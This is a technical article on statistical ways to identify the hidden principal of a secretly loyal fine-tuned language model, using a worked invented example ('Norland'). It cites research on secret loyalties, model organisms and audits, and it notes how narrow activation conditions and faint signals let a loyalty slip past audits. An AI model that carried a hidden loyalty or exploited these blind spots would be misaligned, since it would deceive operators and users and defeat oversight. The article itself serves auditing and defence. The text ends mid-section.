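# Finding what a fine-tuned language model overrepresents compared with its base: statistical methods and the search for an unknown principal

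## The task: naming an unknown principal from two sets of samples

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. Developers use it to turn a raw predictor of web text into a chat assistant, and then to give the assistant a tone, a speciality or a set of rules. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and so changes which words the model tends to produce. An auditor who has the model from before and after fine-tuning can give both versions the same prompts and compare their outputs. This comparison matters most when someone may have used fine-tuning to secretly bias the model towards a particular person, company or government.

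A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every step it computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, the logit. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual conversion of logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then draws the next token according to these probabilities. Fine-tuning shifts the logits, and mostly changes how much the model favors things it could already do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies that support this, some of which found that the weights stay very close to their earlier values. A name that comes up too often after fine-tuning is therefore likely to be one that the base model also knew and sometimes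 used.

### Principals and secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That actor is the principal. It could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* rates the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, above government officials and foreign adversaries. A LessWrong post comparing secret loyalties with other kinds of scheming points out that the principal could also be a role, such as the presidency of the United States. In that case, there may be no single personal name to find.

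A loyalty of this kind may stay hidden most of the time. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable increase over a baseline in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, where the increase occurs only under an activation condition. In the paper's experiment, the condition was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help a certain politician. The models in the experiment are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known unwanted behaviour so that they can test audits on them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 more, with 14 behaviours that include secret geopolitical loyalties.

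An outside auditor generally doesn't know a model organism's principal, though the people who built it do. Apart Research and Formation Research therefore withheld the principal in the auditing exercise described in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 including technical insiders at the leading laboratories, and concludes that a defender can just list them and test each one.

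Testing each name on a list of candidates works if the list includes the right name and the test meets the activation condition. Neither is certain, and a longer list produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly flags one innocent name in twenty would flag about 100 of 2,000 candidates. The advantage of comparing the fine-tuned model with its base is that the names come from the data.

### The two samples

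A suitable notation comes from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which tests whether a company selling access to a model serves the one it advertises. Let $\pi$ be a distribution over prompts. For each prompt $x$ drawn from $\pi$, the auditor collects one response from $P(\cdot \mid x)$, the output distribution of the base model, and one from $Q(\cdot \mid x)$, that of the tuned model. The base model is the checkpoint, or saved copy, from which the suspect training started, and the tuned model is the result of that training. Length limits, system prompts and sampling settings must be the same for both models. A system prompt alone can change a model's style considerably. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček found that GPT-3.5-turbo with the long ChatGPT system prompt was closer in style to newer OpenAI models than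 to itself with a short system prompt.

A method for finding the principal takes the two sets of responses and returns a ranked list of words, themes, or whole statements such as "the tuned model brings up foreign aid more often". Some methods skip the sampling and compare the two models' logits on a fixed text, but they also return a ranked list. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) ranks tokens this way and assumes no knowledge of what the fine-tuning was about.

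In an invented example, an auditor gives the same 1,000 prompts to both models and collects 200 words per response, or 200,000 words per model. The name of a fictional state, "Norland", appears 24 times in the tuned model's text and 6 times in the base model's, or 120 and 30 times per million words. The tuned model uses the name four times as often, but at least 976 of its 1,000 responses do not contain it, and someone who read fifty of them at random would see it about once. Thousands of other words also differ in frequency between the two samples, many by chance. Whether Norland stands out among them depends on how the words are scored, and log-odds with an informative prior is the natural score to try first on these counts.

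### Three separate questions

With two such samples, an auditor can ask whether the models differ at all, how they differ, and whether the tuned model really favours a named candidate. A good answer to one of these questions may be almost no help with the others.

Detecting that two models differ is easier than naming the principal. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send each model the single letter "x" and record the log probabilities for the first output token. They average the values for each token and take the mean gap between the two models' averages. Then they shuffle the pooled results many times to see how often chance alone gives a gap as large. On 290 altered copies of five open models, the method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices in place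 of the full weights, was harder to detect for every method they tried. The *AuditBench* team used LoRA, as did Lamerton and Roger. Gao and colleagues used only the models' text. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on computer code, had it continue passages from Wikipedia, and could tell it from the original more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples.

That last result is encouraging because it means training on one subject can detectably change text about another. But neither test's output would give an auditor a name, and Chauvin and colleagues state that they do not try to distinguish between sources of change.

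The size of the change is no better a guide. The standard measure is KL divergence, which for two next-token distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and researchers usually average over all positions in a set of responses. Lamerton and Roger report 0.0043 nats per token on ordinary chat for their mid-sized model, which is very little. Norland would need far less. Suppose the name is one token, and that its probability rises from 30 to 120 per million at every position. The rise adds about 0.00005 nats, roughly a ninetieth of that already tiny figure. A small KL divergence is thus compatible with a fourfold preference for somebody, and a large one may reflect nothing worse than a new habit of writing bullet points.

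To learn what the difference is, an auditor needs a method that was not built around a particular suspicion. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, argue that ordinary evaluations find only what their designers thought to test for. Model diffing, the study of what changed between two models, is meant to catch the rest. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a comparison of the internal activations of models from different companies, with no target set in advance, that found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama3-8B-Instruct. But nobody took much trouble to hide those political leanings, and a loyalty that activates only under a narrow condition would leave fewer traces to compare.

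Testing whether the tuned model favours a named candidate requires a controlled comparison in which only the name changes. Lamerton and Roger replaced the real principal in their audit with four other politicians. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests for self-interest in a similar way. Models read the same post, tagged with their own maker, another company or no company, and then estimate the chance that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Each model gave 3,000 answers with its own maker's tag, 3,000 with no tag and 15,000 with other companies' tags. Gemini's estimates moved against its maker, Google.

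Such tests also show that favouritism is common even when nobody planted it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) scores released models on how partial they are to their own makers in stories of corporate controversy. At least twelve scored above zero with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, from Grok 4.20 at +0.183 down to GPT-5.5 at +0.031. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures biases towards politicians, companies and countries in 16 models, and its bias scores were as usable on the base version of Llama-3-70B as on the instruction-trained one. A test of the tuned model alone would therefore flag many names that are not the principal. For Norland, the auditor should run the swap on both models, with a comparable state in Norland's place, and see whether the preference grew during the suspect training. The prompts should be held-out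 data, separate from the 1,000 that produced the name, because a word that topped the list partly by luck will score well again on the same text.

### Measuring success

Every lead has to be tested this way, so the useful measure of a method is how high it ranks the true principal. If Norland ranks third, the auditor tests only two wrong names before reaching it, but a method that ranks it four-hundredth is of no practical help, even though it has detected a real difference.

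Published experiments measure success in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues let an investigating AI agent make ten predictions and count a success if any of them captures the planted behaviour, which amounts to requiring a rank of ten or better. Kocher and colleagues report the share of listed tokens that are relevant to the fine-tuning. That suits a model trained on documents about baking cakes, where dozens of words are relevant. But a principal may have only one name and a few related words, such as a capital city and a president, so a list with Norland at the top could still score low. Kocher and colleagues do note that a small share can be enough to identify the subject. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which also starts with only a base model and its fine-tune, concludes that the scores of two earlier methods cannot be compared, because one was evaluated on how many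 individual inputs it flagged correctly and the other on how well an AI agent described the whole model.

Rank also has a drawback, since only someone who already knows the principal can compute it. It can therefore grade methods on model organisms, where the principal is known, but not in a real audit. In an audit, some candidate will always top the list, even if the model has no principal.

### Which model to compare with

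Many researchers use "base model" to mean a raw pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. A raw model is usually the wrong reference for a sample contrast. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts to continue. The raw models continued them, but the instruction-tuned models tended to treat the passage as a problem to solve, summarising it, rating it or answering questions in it until a system prompt told them to continue the text. Vocabulary also differs. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which GPT-4o used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate, while raw Llama models stayed closer to human writing. If a chat model is compared with a raw model, words like these will fill the top of the list, far above Norland at four to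 one.

The right reference is the last checkpoint before the suspect training. In most of the experiments on planted behaviours, this checkpoint is already a chat model. Lamerton and Roger start from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, and the main *AuditBench* models start from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Both sets of samples then share the assistant's style, so comparing them removes most of it.

The choice of comparison model made little difference in one experiment. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on false facts, then compared their internal activations with those of the original chat model and, separately, with those of the raw model. An AI agent that read the differences identified the subject about equally well in both cases, although the signal was weaker against the raw model. But each fine-tuned model had trained on documents about a single topic, and the researchers warn that such narrow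 training leaves unrealistically strong traces. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents' average grade fell below the one for naming the broad topic. A loyalty that shows in 24 words out of 200,000 is too faint for the comparison to weaken the signal further.

An auditor may not be able to get the right checkpoint, since developers often release only the finished model. Even with that checkpoint, the comparison won't reveal the loyalty if someone planted it earlier in training, because both models then have it and "Norland" appears about as often in one sample as in the other.

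## Log-odds with an informative prior: speeches in the US Senate

The score comes from political science. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, looked for the words that separate Democratic from Republican speeches in the US Senate. Their main example uses speeches from 1999 and 2000 about abortion, a subject familiar enough that most readers can judge whether a list of words makes sense. They reduced words to stems, so that "baby" and "babies" both count as "babi", and counted how often each party used each stem. An auditor has the same kind of data, with responses from the tuned and base models in place of the two parties' speeches.

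Monroe and colleagues sorted the speeches by subject before comparing the parties. Otherwise a party that spoke more often about defence would seem to have a distinctive vocabulary. A sample contrast already controls for much of the variation in subject, because both models answer the same prompts.

### What the simpler scores put on top

The crudest score subtracts one party's count of a word from the other's. In speeches on abortion, it labeled "the", "of" and "and" as Republican words because Republicans spoke more and so used common words more often.

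Dividing each count by the party's total number of words removes that problem and gives the difference of proportions. This score picked up a real contrast, with Republicans speaking more of babies and Democrats more of women. But "to" headed the Democratic list, which also included "my", "and" and "for", and the Republican list had "the", "of", "not" and "be". The cause is sampling noise. If two speakers have identical habits, their counts for a word each uses about 1,000 times will typically differ by about 45 through chance alone, compared with four or five for a word each uses about ten times. A score based on the size of the gap therefore favours common words, whether or not the gap is meaningful.

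Ratios have the opposite fault, because they favor obscure words. If a word makes up a proportion $f$ of a party's text, its odds are $f/(1-f)$, and dividing one party's odds by the other's gives the odds ratio. The odds of a Republican using "babi" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the odds for "April" were 7.4 times as high. When only one party uses a word, the ratio is infinite. With those words included, the most Democratic words on abortion include "bankruptci" and "ratifi", and the most Republican include "Chines" and "industri". Monroe and colleagues tried dropping such words, and then tried adding a small constant to the counts, but obscure words still ranked highest both times. Some of these words can be explained. For example, Senator Charles Schumer, a Democrat, had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from escaping fines by declaring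 bankruptcy, but few people would choose "bankruptcy" as the word that best sums up the parties' disagreement.

Ratios cause the same trouble with text from language models. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the raw and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. They kept the words whose frequency differed significantly and ranked them by percentage increase. "Nuanced" came first, rising from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. But "radar", "flake" and "theanine" were also near the top, and fourteen of the leading words had the same rate of 0.6 per million in the raw model's text, which is one or two uses in about two million words. Juzek and Ward traced "radar" to a few source abstracts that discussed it. Only the Instruct model carried the word over into its continuations. An auditor whose prompts mention Norland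 could get a false lead in the same way.

A common fix is to ignore words below some minimum count. Monroe and colleagues object that the top of the list then fills with words just above the minimum. A minimum can also exclude the name of a hidden principal. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026), which compares human-written abstracts with AI-rewritten versions, keeps only words with at least five uses in both collections. Norland, with six uses in the base sample, would just qualify under that rule, but a name that the base model never mentioned would be excluded however often the tuned model used it.

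Search engines have long used another score, tf-idf. In its usual form, it multiplies a word's frequency $f$ in a document by $\ln(1/d)$, where $d$ is the share of documents that contain the word. If each party's speeches count as one document, any word that both parties use has $d=1$ and scores zero. Only words exclusive to one party get a nonzero score, so the list matches the one from infinite odds ratios. Leaving out the logarithm gives almost the same ranking as the difference of proportions. The usual form is useless to the auditor because it gives a score of zero to any principal that the base model mentioned even once, and the base model mentioned Norland six times.

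The table applies these scores to the invented audit, in which each model wrote 200,000 words. It adds the style word "however" and the word "theodolite", which the tuned model happened to use five times. The next part derives the score in the last column.

| Word | Tuned / base uses | Difference of proportions (per million) | Odds ratio | tf-idf (per million) | Log-odds score with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
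| Norland | 24 / 6 | 90 | 4.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| however | 1,200 / 900 | 1,500 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.4 |
| theodolite | 5 / 0 | 25 | infinite | 17 | 1.3 |

Norland is not at the top of any column.

### Deriving the score

Monroe and colleagues assume that each side chooses its words independently, with a fixed probability for each word that can differ between the two sides. Repeated mentions within one response violate the independence assumption. Let $y_T$ and $y_B$ be the number of times the tuned and base models used word $w$, and $n_T$ and $n_B$ the total number of words each model wrote.

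The prior represents what the analyst expects before looking at the samples. It works like imaginary background text, added equally to both sides. This text is $a_0$ words long and contains word $w$ $a_w$ times, in line with the word's ordinary frequency. If "the" makes up 5% of ordinary text and $a_0$ is 10,000, each side gets 500 extra uses of "the". Because both sides receive the same addition, it pulls their proportions together, and a word needs a fair amount of real evidence to stand apart. The difference between the two log-odds is then

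$$\delta_w=\log\frac{y_T+a_w}{n_T+a_0-y_T-a_w}-\log\frac{y_B+a_w}{n_B+a_0-y_B-a_w}$$

Each fraction divides the uses of $w$ by the uses of all other words. Without the prior, $\delta_w$ is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so obscure words would still rank highest.

What changes the ranking is dividing by the uncertainty. A count of $y$ random events typically varies by about $\sqrt{y}$, which is a fraction $1/\sqrt{y}$ of the count. The logarithm of the count varies by roughly that fraction, so its variance is about $1/y$. The two sides vary independently and their variances add up:

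$$\sigma_w^2\approx\frac{1}{y_T+a_w}+\frac{1}{y_B+a_w},\qquad z_w=\frac{\delta_w}{\sigma_w}$$

The score $z_w$ measures how many standard deviations the difference lies from zero. A positive score means the tuned model uses the word more.

In this example, the background frequencies come from the two samples combined. The name Norland appears 30 times in 400,000 words, or 75 times per million, so an imaginary text of 10,000 words would contain it 0.75 times. The adjusted counts are 24.75 and 6.75. The log-odds differ by about 1.30, the standard deviation is 0.43, and the score is 3.0. "However" appears 2,100 times in the combined samples, which gives it a prior count of 52.5. Its log-odds differ by only 0.28, but the standard deviation is 0.043 and the score is 6.4. "Theodolite" has the most lopsided counts of the three but scores only 1.3, because it never appears in the base model's sample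 and the prior adds very little to that zero, which makes the standard deviation large.

So the score filters out stray words, but it shouldn't be expected to filter out "however". The tuned model really does use "however" a third more often, and 2,100 uses are better evidence of a difference than 30. An auditor looking for a principal cares what the difference is about, and the score measures only how strong the evidence is that a difference exists.

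Researchers sometimes simplify the formula. *InsideOut* (2025), a study of model-written interview scripts, for example, adds the same constant to every word's count and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the raw counts. This is a problem only when the two collections differ in length. Suppose a tuned model writes responses 20% longer than its base but uses each word at the same rate. A word with 900 uses in the base sample would then have 1,080 in the tuned one and score about 4, though only the length of the text has changed.

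Dividing by the uncertainty changed the Senate word lists greatly. With a negligible prior, the Democratic list now featured "women", "woman" and "right", and the Republican list featured "babi" and terms from the debate over late abortions. Some function words, including "the", "of" and "my", still ranked too high. Monroe and colleagues then took the background frequencies from Senate speeches on all subjects and gave each party 500 imaginary words per day. In the Republican top twenty, the stems of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be".

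### Choosing the background text

This last result looks like what the auditor needs, since function words fell in the ranking and meaningful words rose. Whether it carries over to Norland depends on where the background text comes from.

If the auditor keeps the frequencies from the two combined samples but raises $a_0$ from 10,000 to 200,000, the imaginary text becomes as long as each real sample. Norland gets 15 imaginary uses per side and its score falls to 2.3. "However" gets 1,050 and its score falls to 4.6. Both scores drop by about a quarter, so their order stays the same. When the frequencies come from the samples themselves, every word gets imaginary uses in proportion to its real ones, so the prior shrinks all the scores by roughly the same factor.

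*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), which uses log-odds to find the words that mark a style, goes further and sets each word's prior count to its total count in both collections. In the Norland audit, this prior would amount to an imaginary text of 400,000 words, and "Norland" would score 1.9 and "however" 3.8. A prior this strong suits a method that needs a few very reliable words, but it works poorly for finding a name with a faint signal.

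The Senate prior changed the order because its background text covered other subjects. "The" is common everywhere, so it received many imaginary uses, while "infant" is common in speeches about abortion but rare elsewhere, so it received few. An auditor can build a similar prior by having the base model answer many unrelated prompts. Suppose that "however" is as frequent in those answers as in the base sample, at 4,500 per million words, and that Norland appears once per million. With $a_0$ at two million words, "however" gets 9,000 imaginary uses per side and its score falls to 2.1. Norland gets two per side and still scores 2.9, so the name now ranks above the style word with the same 24 and 6 actual uses.

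This remedy depends heavily on Norland being obscure. If the background text mentioned Norland 30 times per million, as often as the base sample does, the name would score 1.5 and fall below "however" again. The principals that auditors worry about most include large states and heads of government, which models mention very often. A background-text prior would lower their scores along with those of the style words.

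With a prior this large, the score also stops working as a statistical test. Monroe and colleagues derive the variance by assuming that the real counts are much larger than the prior counts, but for "however" the prior count is now more than seven times the larger of the two real counts. The score can still rank words, but standard thresholds no longer apply. Since $a_0$ can decide which word comes first, someone who adjusts it while looking at the list can put almost any word they already suspect near the top. An auditor should therefore fix $a_0$ beforehand, ideally by trying out values on model organisms with known principals.

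Researchers often use whatever background text is available. *Artificial Impressions* (2025), for example, uses 10,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The prompts are written by people, who probably use an assistant's stock phrases much less than assistants do. A prior based on them would therefore give those phrases too few imaginary uses, leaving many of them ranked high in a comparison of two models. The base model's own text is the better choice for an audit, and generating it takes only computing time.

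### Testing thousands of words at once

Monroe and colleagues mark words that score beyond 1.96 in either direction. A word that the two models use at the same rate has a one in twenty chance of passing this threshold, so about 1,000 of 20,000 such words would be expected to pass. About 55 would score at least as far from zero as Norland, and the tuned model would use the word more in half of those cases. These figures are approximate because the bell curve behind them fits very rare words badly, but a score of 3.0 is still not remarkable in a large vocabulary.

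The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Limiting the probability of even one false alarm to 5% across 20,000 words requires each word to have a p-value of at most $0.05/20{,}000$, or 0.0000025, which corresponds to a score of about 4.7. "However" passes with a score of 6.4, and "Norland" fails.

Norland would need about two and a half times as much text to clear the threshold, or 2,500 prompts and 500,000 words per model, because the score grows roughly with the square root of the sample size. At the same rates, the name would then appear 60 times against 15 and score about 4.8. This is so close to the threshold that, with chance variation in the counts, the name would clear it only about half the time. An auditor can easily sample more text. But the extra text also raises the score for "however" to above 10, so a larger sample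 can show that Norland's excess isn't due to chance but doesn't move the name closer to the top of the ranking.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict standard. Bonferroni's method limits the probability of making any false discovery at all. Theirs limits the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false discoveries among all the discoveries made. If no word truly differs, the two standards are equivalent, and otherwise theirs allows more discoveries. The procedure takes the p-value of each word, which is the probability of a score at least that extreme if the models did not differ, and sorts the $m$ values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest $k$ for which

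$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated rate, often 5%, and accepts the first $k$ words.

Norland's p-value is about 0.0028. With 20,000 words and $q$ at 5%, the name is included in the list of significant words if about 1,100 words have p-values at least that small. That depends on how much else the fine-tuning changed. Norland will be left out if the model's style stayed the same, because only a few words will differ, but a large change in style will give enough words small p-values for the name to be included. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the raw one, with about ten times as much text per model and a much bigger change in training. An ordinary fine-tune sampled at 200,000 words would probably produce far fewer than 1,100 such words. If Norland were included, it would be near the bottom of a very long list, where most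 of the false discoveries would also be.

These corrections are more useful for recognising a model that has no principal. Monroe and colleagues wanted a method that could return an almost empty list, so they tried a second kind of prior. This was the Laplace prior, which sets the difference for most words to exactly zero unless the evidence is strong. They tested it on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about. It found tiny differences in only a handful of words, among them "football", "great" and "women". The Laplace prior takes much more computation than the simple formula. An auditor can run a check that takes less computation by drawing two separate samples from the base model and scoring them against each other. Any differences between those samples are due to chance, so Norland's 3.0 can be judged against the resulting scores.

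### Getting a name above the style words

The most direct remedy is to rank names separately. Software that recognises the names of people, places and organisations can extract them from both samples, so that Norland no longer competes with "however". If the samples contain 500 different names, the Bonferroni threshold drops from 4.7 to about 3.9, which Norland would reach with 70% more text. Even without more text, its rank improves. Among 500 names with no real difference in frequency, fewer than one on average would score above 3.0 by chance, so Norland should rank first or second unless the frequencies of other names really differ.

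Unfortunately, other names may well have changed too. Models tend to reuse certain names for invented people. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories under different prompting strategies. With no strategy to prevent repetition, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. "Elara" and "Elias" were common, but the most-used names varied between models and languages, so no fixed exclusion list would catch them all. The paper also cites work that traced one model's habit of writing about an Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Such stories could put "Elias" first in a ranking of names even if nobody intended anything by them. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) documents names that models tend to produce in pairs, so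 one habit can put two false leads on the list. Names that the base model also overuses largely cancel out, which leaves those whose use the suspect training changed. An auditor can often dismiss these because they belong to nobody in particular, but a name as ordinary as "Sarah Chen", which an earlier writer found Claude using repeatedly for an example expert, could also be that of a real executive.

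A list restricted to names will also miss a principal that the model refers to only indirectly.

Another option is to count phrases of two or three words. This helps when a principal's name consists of common words, or when a politician's surname is common but the full name is distinctive. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, used log-odds to find the most typical two-word phrases of five models that had written 145,090 posts and comments in a simulated social network. The list for gpt-oss-20b included "merkle root" and "audit trail", which point to cryptography and record-keeping. The list for GLM-4-32B included "beautifully captures" and "resonates deeply", which reflect only style. Phrases are easier to interpret than single words, but style is just as prominent among them.

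Phrases also divide the evidence into smaller counts. If Norland's mentions were split evenly over three phrases, each would have 8 uses against 2 and score about 1.7. There are also many more distinct phrases than words, and with 200,000 of them the Bonferroni threshold rises to about 5.2. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) compared psychiatric diagnoses written in Polish by clinicians and by language models. They tried phrases of up to three words, with and without common function words, and judged single words without function words the most informative. That was reasonable for a study whose readers could see what the two groups were writing about. An auditor who doesn't know the principal will find it harder to tell which version is most informative, and may choose the one that best fits a suspicion.

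Removing style words before scoring is simpler still. Monroe and colleagues argue against the standard lists of function words, partly because such a list would delete "her", which is plainly political in a debate on abortion. The auditor could safely remove "however", but would need to remove hundreds of other words too. Juzek and Ward's 814 words could serve as a ready-made list, but they include "radar" and "staffing", and deleting "radar" would be a mistake if the principal were a defence contractor.

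Ranking words by their lowest score across settings would make the auditor's problem worse. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used this filter on model-written text in *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, to find which words marked the advice from one model that changed another model's next action during a task. They scored every word separately on simulated science experiments and web tasks, then ranked it by the lower of its two scores. "Fails" scored 48.9 on the science tasks and 14.7 on the web tasks, so it ranked below "however", which scored 19.9 and 15.7. This rule suits a search for words that matter in every setting, but an auditor using it would tend to keep style words, which turn up in every setting, and miss a loyalty with a narrow activation condition, which would show in only one.

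The opposite approach looks more promising, and it follows Monroe and colleagues in comparing the two sides one subject at a time. Suppose that 100 of the auditor's 1,000 prompts concern foreign policy and that all 30 mentions of Norland are in the answers to those. The auditor scores these answers alone, with the imaginary text cut to 1,000 words to match the smaller samples. Norland still has 24 uses against 6 and still scores 3.0. "However", which is spread evenly over all the prompts, falls to 120 uses against 90 and scores 2.0. Norland now ranks above "however", and the auditor has not needed to list names, delete words or assume that Norland is obscure. The drawbacks are that ten groups of prompts require ten times as many tests, and that the grouping has to match the activation condition at least roughly. If the tuned model favoured Norland only when users sounded angry, sorting the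 prompts by subject would leave the mentions scattered across all ten groups, two or three in each.

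## Keyness tests and clumped words: the British National Corpus

Corpus linguists often want to know which words set one corpus, or large collection of text, apart from another. They call a word's tendency to do this its keyness. In *Measuring Keyness*, Evert quotes Mike Scott's 1997 definition of keywords as words that "occur with unusual frequency in a given text". In an audit, the tuned model's responses are the text under study, and the base model's responses provide the usual frequencies for comparison.

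Most of these linguists rank words with the log-likelihood ratio test, which Ted Dunning introduced to text analysis. *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) surveyed 47 articles and found that about 80% relied on this test.

### Dunning's statistic

The usual tool before then was the chi-squared test, which assumes that counts follow a bell curve. That assumption fails for rare words, and most words are rare. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, looked for pairs of words that occur together unusually often in about 32,000 words of text from a Swiss bank. Nearly all the pairs that the chi-squared test ranked highest, including "window frames", had occurred only once. Of the 2,693 pairs, 2,682 were too rare for the test to be valid.

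Dunning's alternative compares two explanations of the counts. In the first, both models use the word at the same rate, and in the second, each has its own rate. The likelihood of an explanation is the probability it gives to the observed counts. For a word with $y$ uses among $n$ words and a rate of $p$, its logarithm is, apart from a constant that cancels out,

$$\log L(p;y,n)=y\log p+(n-y)\log(1-p)$$

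The statistic, often written $G^2$, is twice the gap between the two explanations:

$$G^2=2\left[\log L(p_T;y_T,n_T)+\log L(p_B;y_B,n_B)-\log L(p;y_T,n_T)-\log L(p;y_B,n_B)\right]$$

Here $p_T=y_T/n_T$ and $p_B=y_B/n_B$ are the separate rates, and $p$ is the rate in the two samples combined. If the models shared one rate, each would be expected to mention Norland 15 times. The terms for all the other words nearly cancel, which leaves

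$$G^2\approx 2\left[24\ln\frac{24}{15}+6\ln\frac{6}{15}\right]\approx 11.6$$

Two models with the same rate would produce a value this large about seven times in 10,000. "However" scores 43 and "theodolite" 6.9, so the three words rank in the same order as under log-odds. The chi-squared test would have given Norland 10.8. Dunning's correction matters more when one sample is much smaller than the other.

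### Why names clump

The p-value of 0.0007 is calculated as if every word were a separate draw, like the flip of a weighted coin. Dunning acknowledged that words in a text are not independent, but thought the dependence faded quickly with distance. He also noted that a change of topic can change a word's frequency. The frequency of a name depends heavily on topic. A response that mentions Norland once is quite likely to be about Norland, and so to mention it again.

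*Toward more careful corpus statistics* (Gries, 2022) cites Kenneth Church's rule for clumped words, named after the Panamanian ruler Manuel Noriega. If the chance of one "Noriega" in a text is $p$, the chance of two is closer to $p/2$ than to $p^2$. For example, if 3 responses in 1,000 mention a name, about 9 in a million would mention it twice under independence, compared with 1,500 in a million under Church's rule.

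Suppose the tuned model's 24 mentions of Norland come from three responses with eight mentions each, and the base model's 6 come from three responses to other prompts, with two each. $G^2$ is still 11.6, because the formula uses only the totals. But each model mentioned Norland in three responses out of 1,000, so there is no evidence that the tuned model is more likely to mention Norland in a response.

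If a word always appears in groups of $c$, then $y$ mentions represent only $y/c$ independent events, and the variance of the count is $cy$ instead of $y$. Log-odds scores also assume that mentions are independent. Correcting for groups of eight and two lowers Norland's score from 3.0 to about 1.7.

### Matilda and the random halves

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) examines how much this matters in real text. The study uses the prose fiction in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, which includes 409 texts by authors whose gender is known, with about 15.6 million words in total. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times, and both the chi-squared and log-likelihood tests gave p-values below 0.0001 for the difference. But all the men's uses came from one text, and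 the women's came from four.

Three of the other tests in the study use the word's frequency in each text. Welch's t-test, which compares the average frequencies, gave a p-value of 0.44 for "Matilda". The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the texts by frequency and compares the ranks, gave 0.19. The bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws new sets of texts from the originals to see how much the result varies, gave 0.78. A sixth test, which uses the gaps between successive uses of a word, gave 0.58.

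To find out which tests were right in general, Lijffijt and colleagues compared random groups of texts, between which there was no real difference. They took the first 2,000 words of each text, randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups, and tested 3,302 words, repeating this 500 times. A sound test would give a p-value below 0.1 in 10% of the splits, below 0.01 in 1%, and so on. The log-likelihood test's p-values departed detectably from this pattern for 65% of the words, and the chi-squared test's for 57.6%. Even the most common and evenly spread words were affected. The Wilcoxon and bootstrap tests' p-values departed from it for only 3.6% of the words, all of them infrequent and unevenly spread.

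When the researchers shuffled individual words between the two sides instead of whole texts, the log-likelihood test gave p-values that were too low for only 3.9% of words, the same share as the Wilcoxon test. So the problem came from words clustering within texts. A stricter threshold cannot correct it, because the size of the error differs from word to word and the ranking changes.

Two of the findings bear on Norland. In the comparison of male and female authors, proper nouns were the most conspicuous group among the words that the chi-squared test flagged and the bootstrap test did not. An auditor who follows the earlier advice to rank names separately is therefore working with the words most prone to this error. For words with only 20 to 50 uses, the two word-level tests almost always failed, the t-test and Wilcoxon test failed nearly half the time, and the bootstrap did best. Norland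 is in that range, with 30 uses in the two samples together.

### Counting responses and resampling prompts

The simplest fix is to record only whether each response contains the name. Because both models answered the same prompts, the auditor can then compare them prompt by prompt with a sign test. The test discards prompts where both models used the name or neither did, since these show no difference. If the models were equally likely to use the name, each remaining prompt would have a 50% chance of being one where the fine-tuned model used it and the base model didn't.

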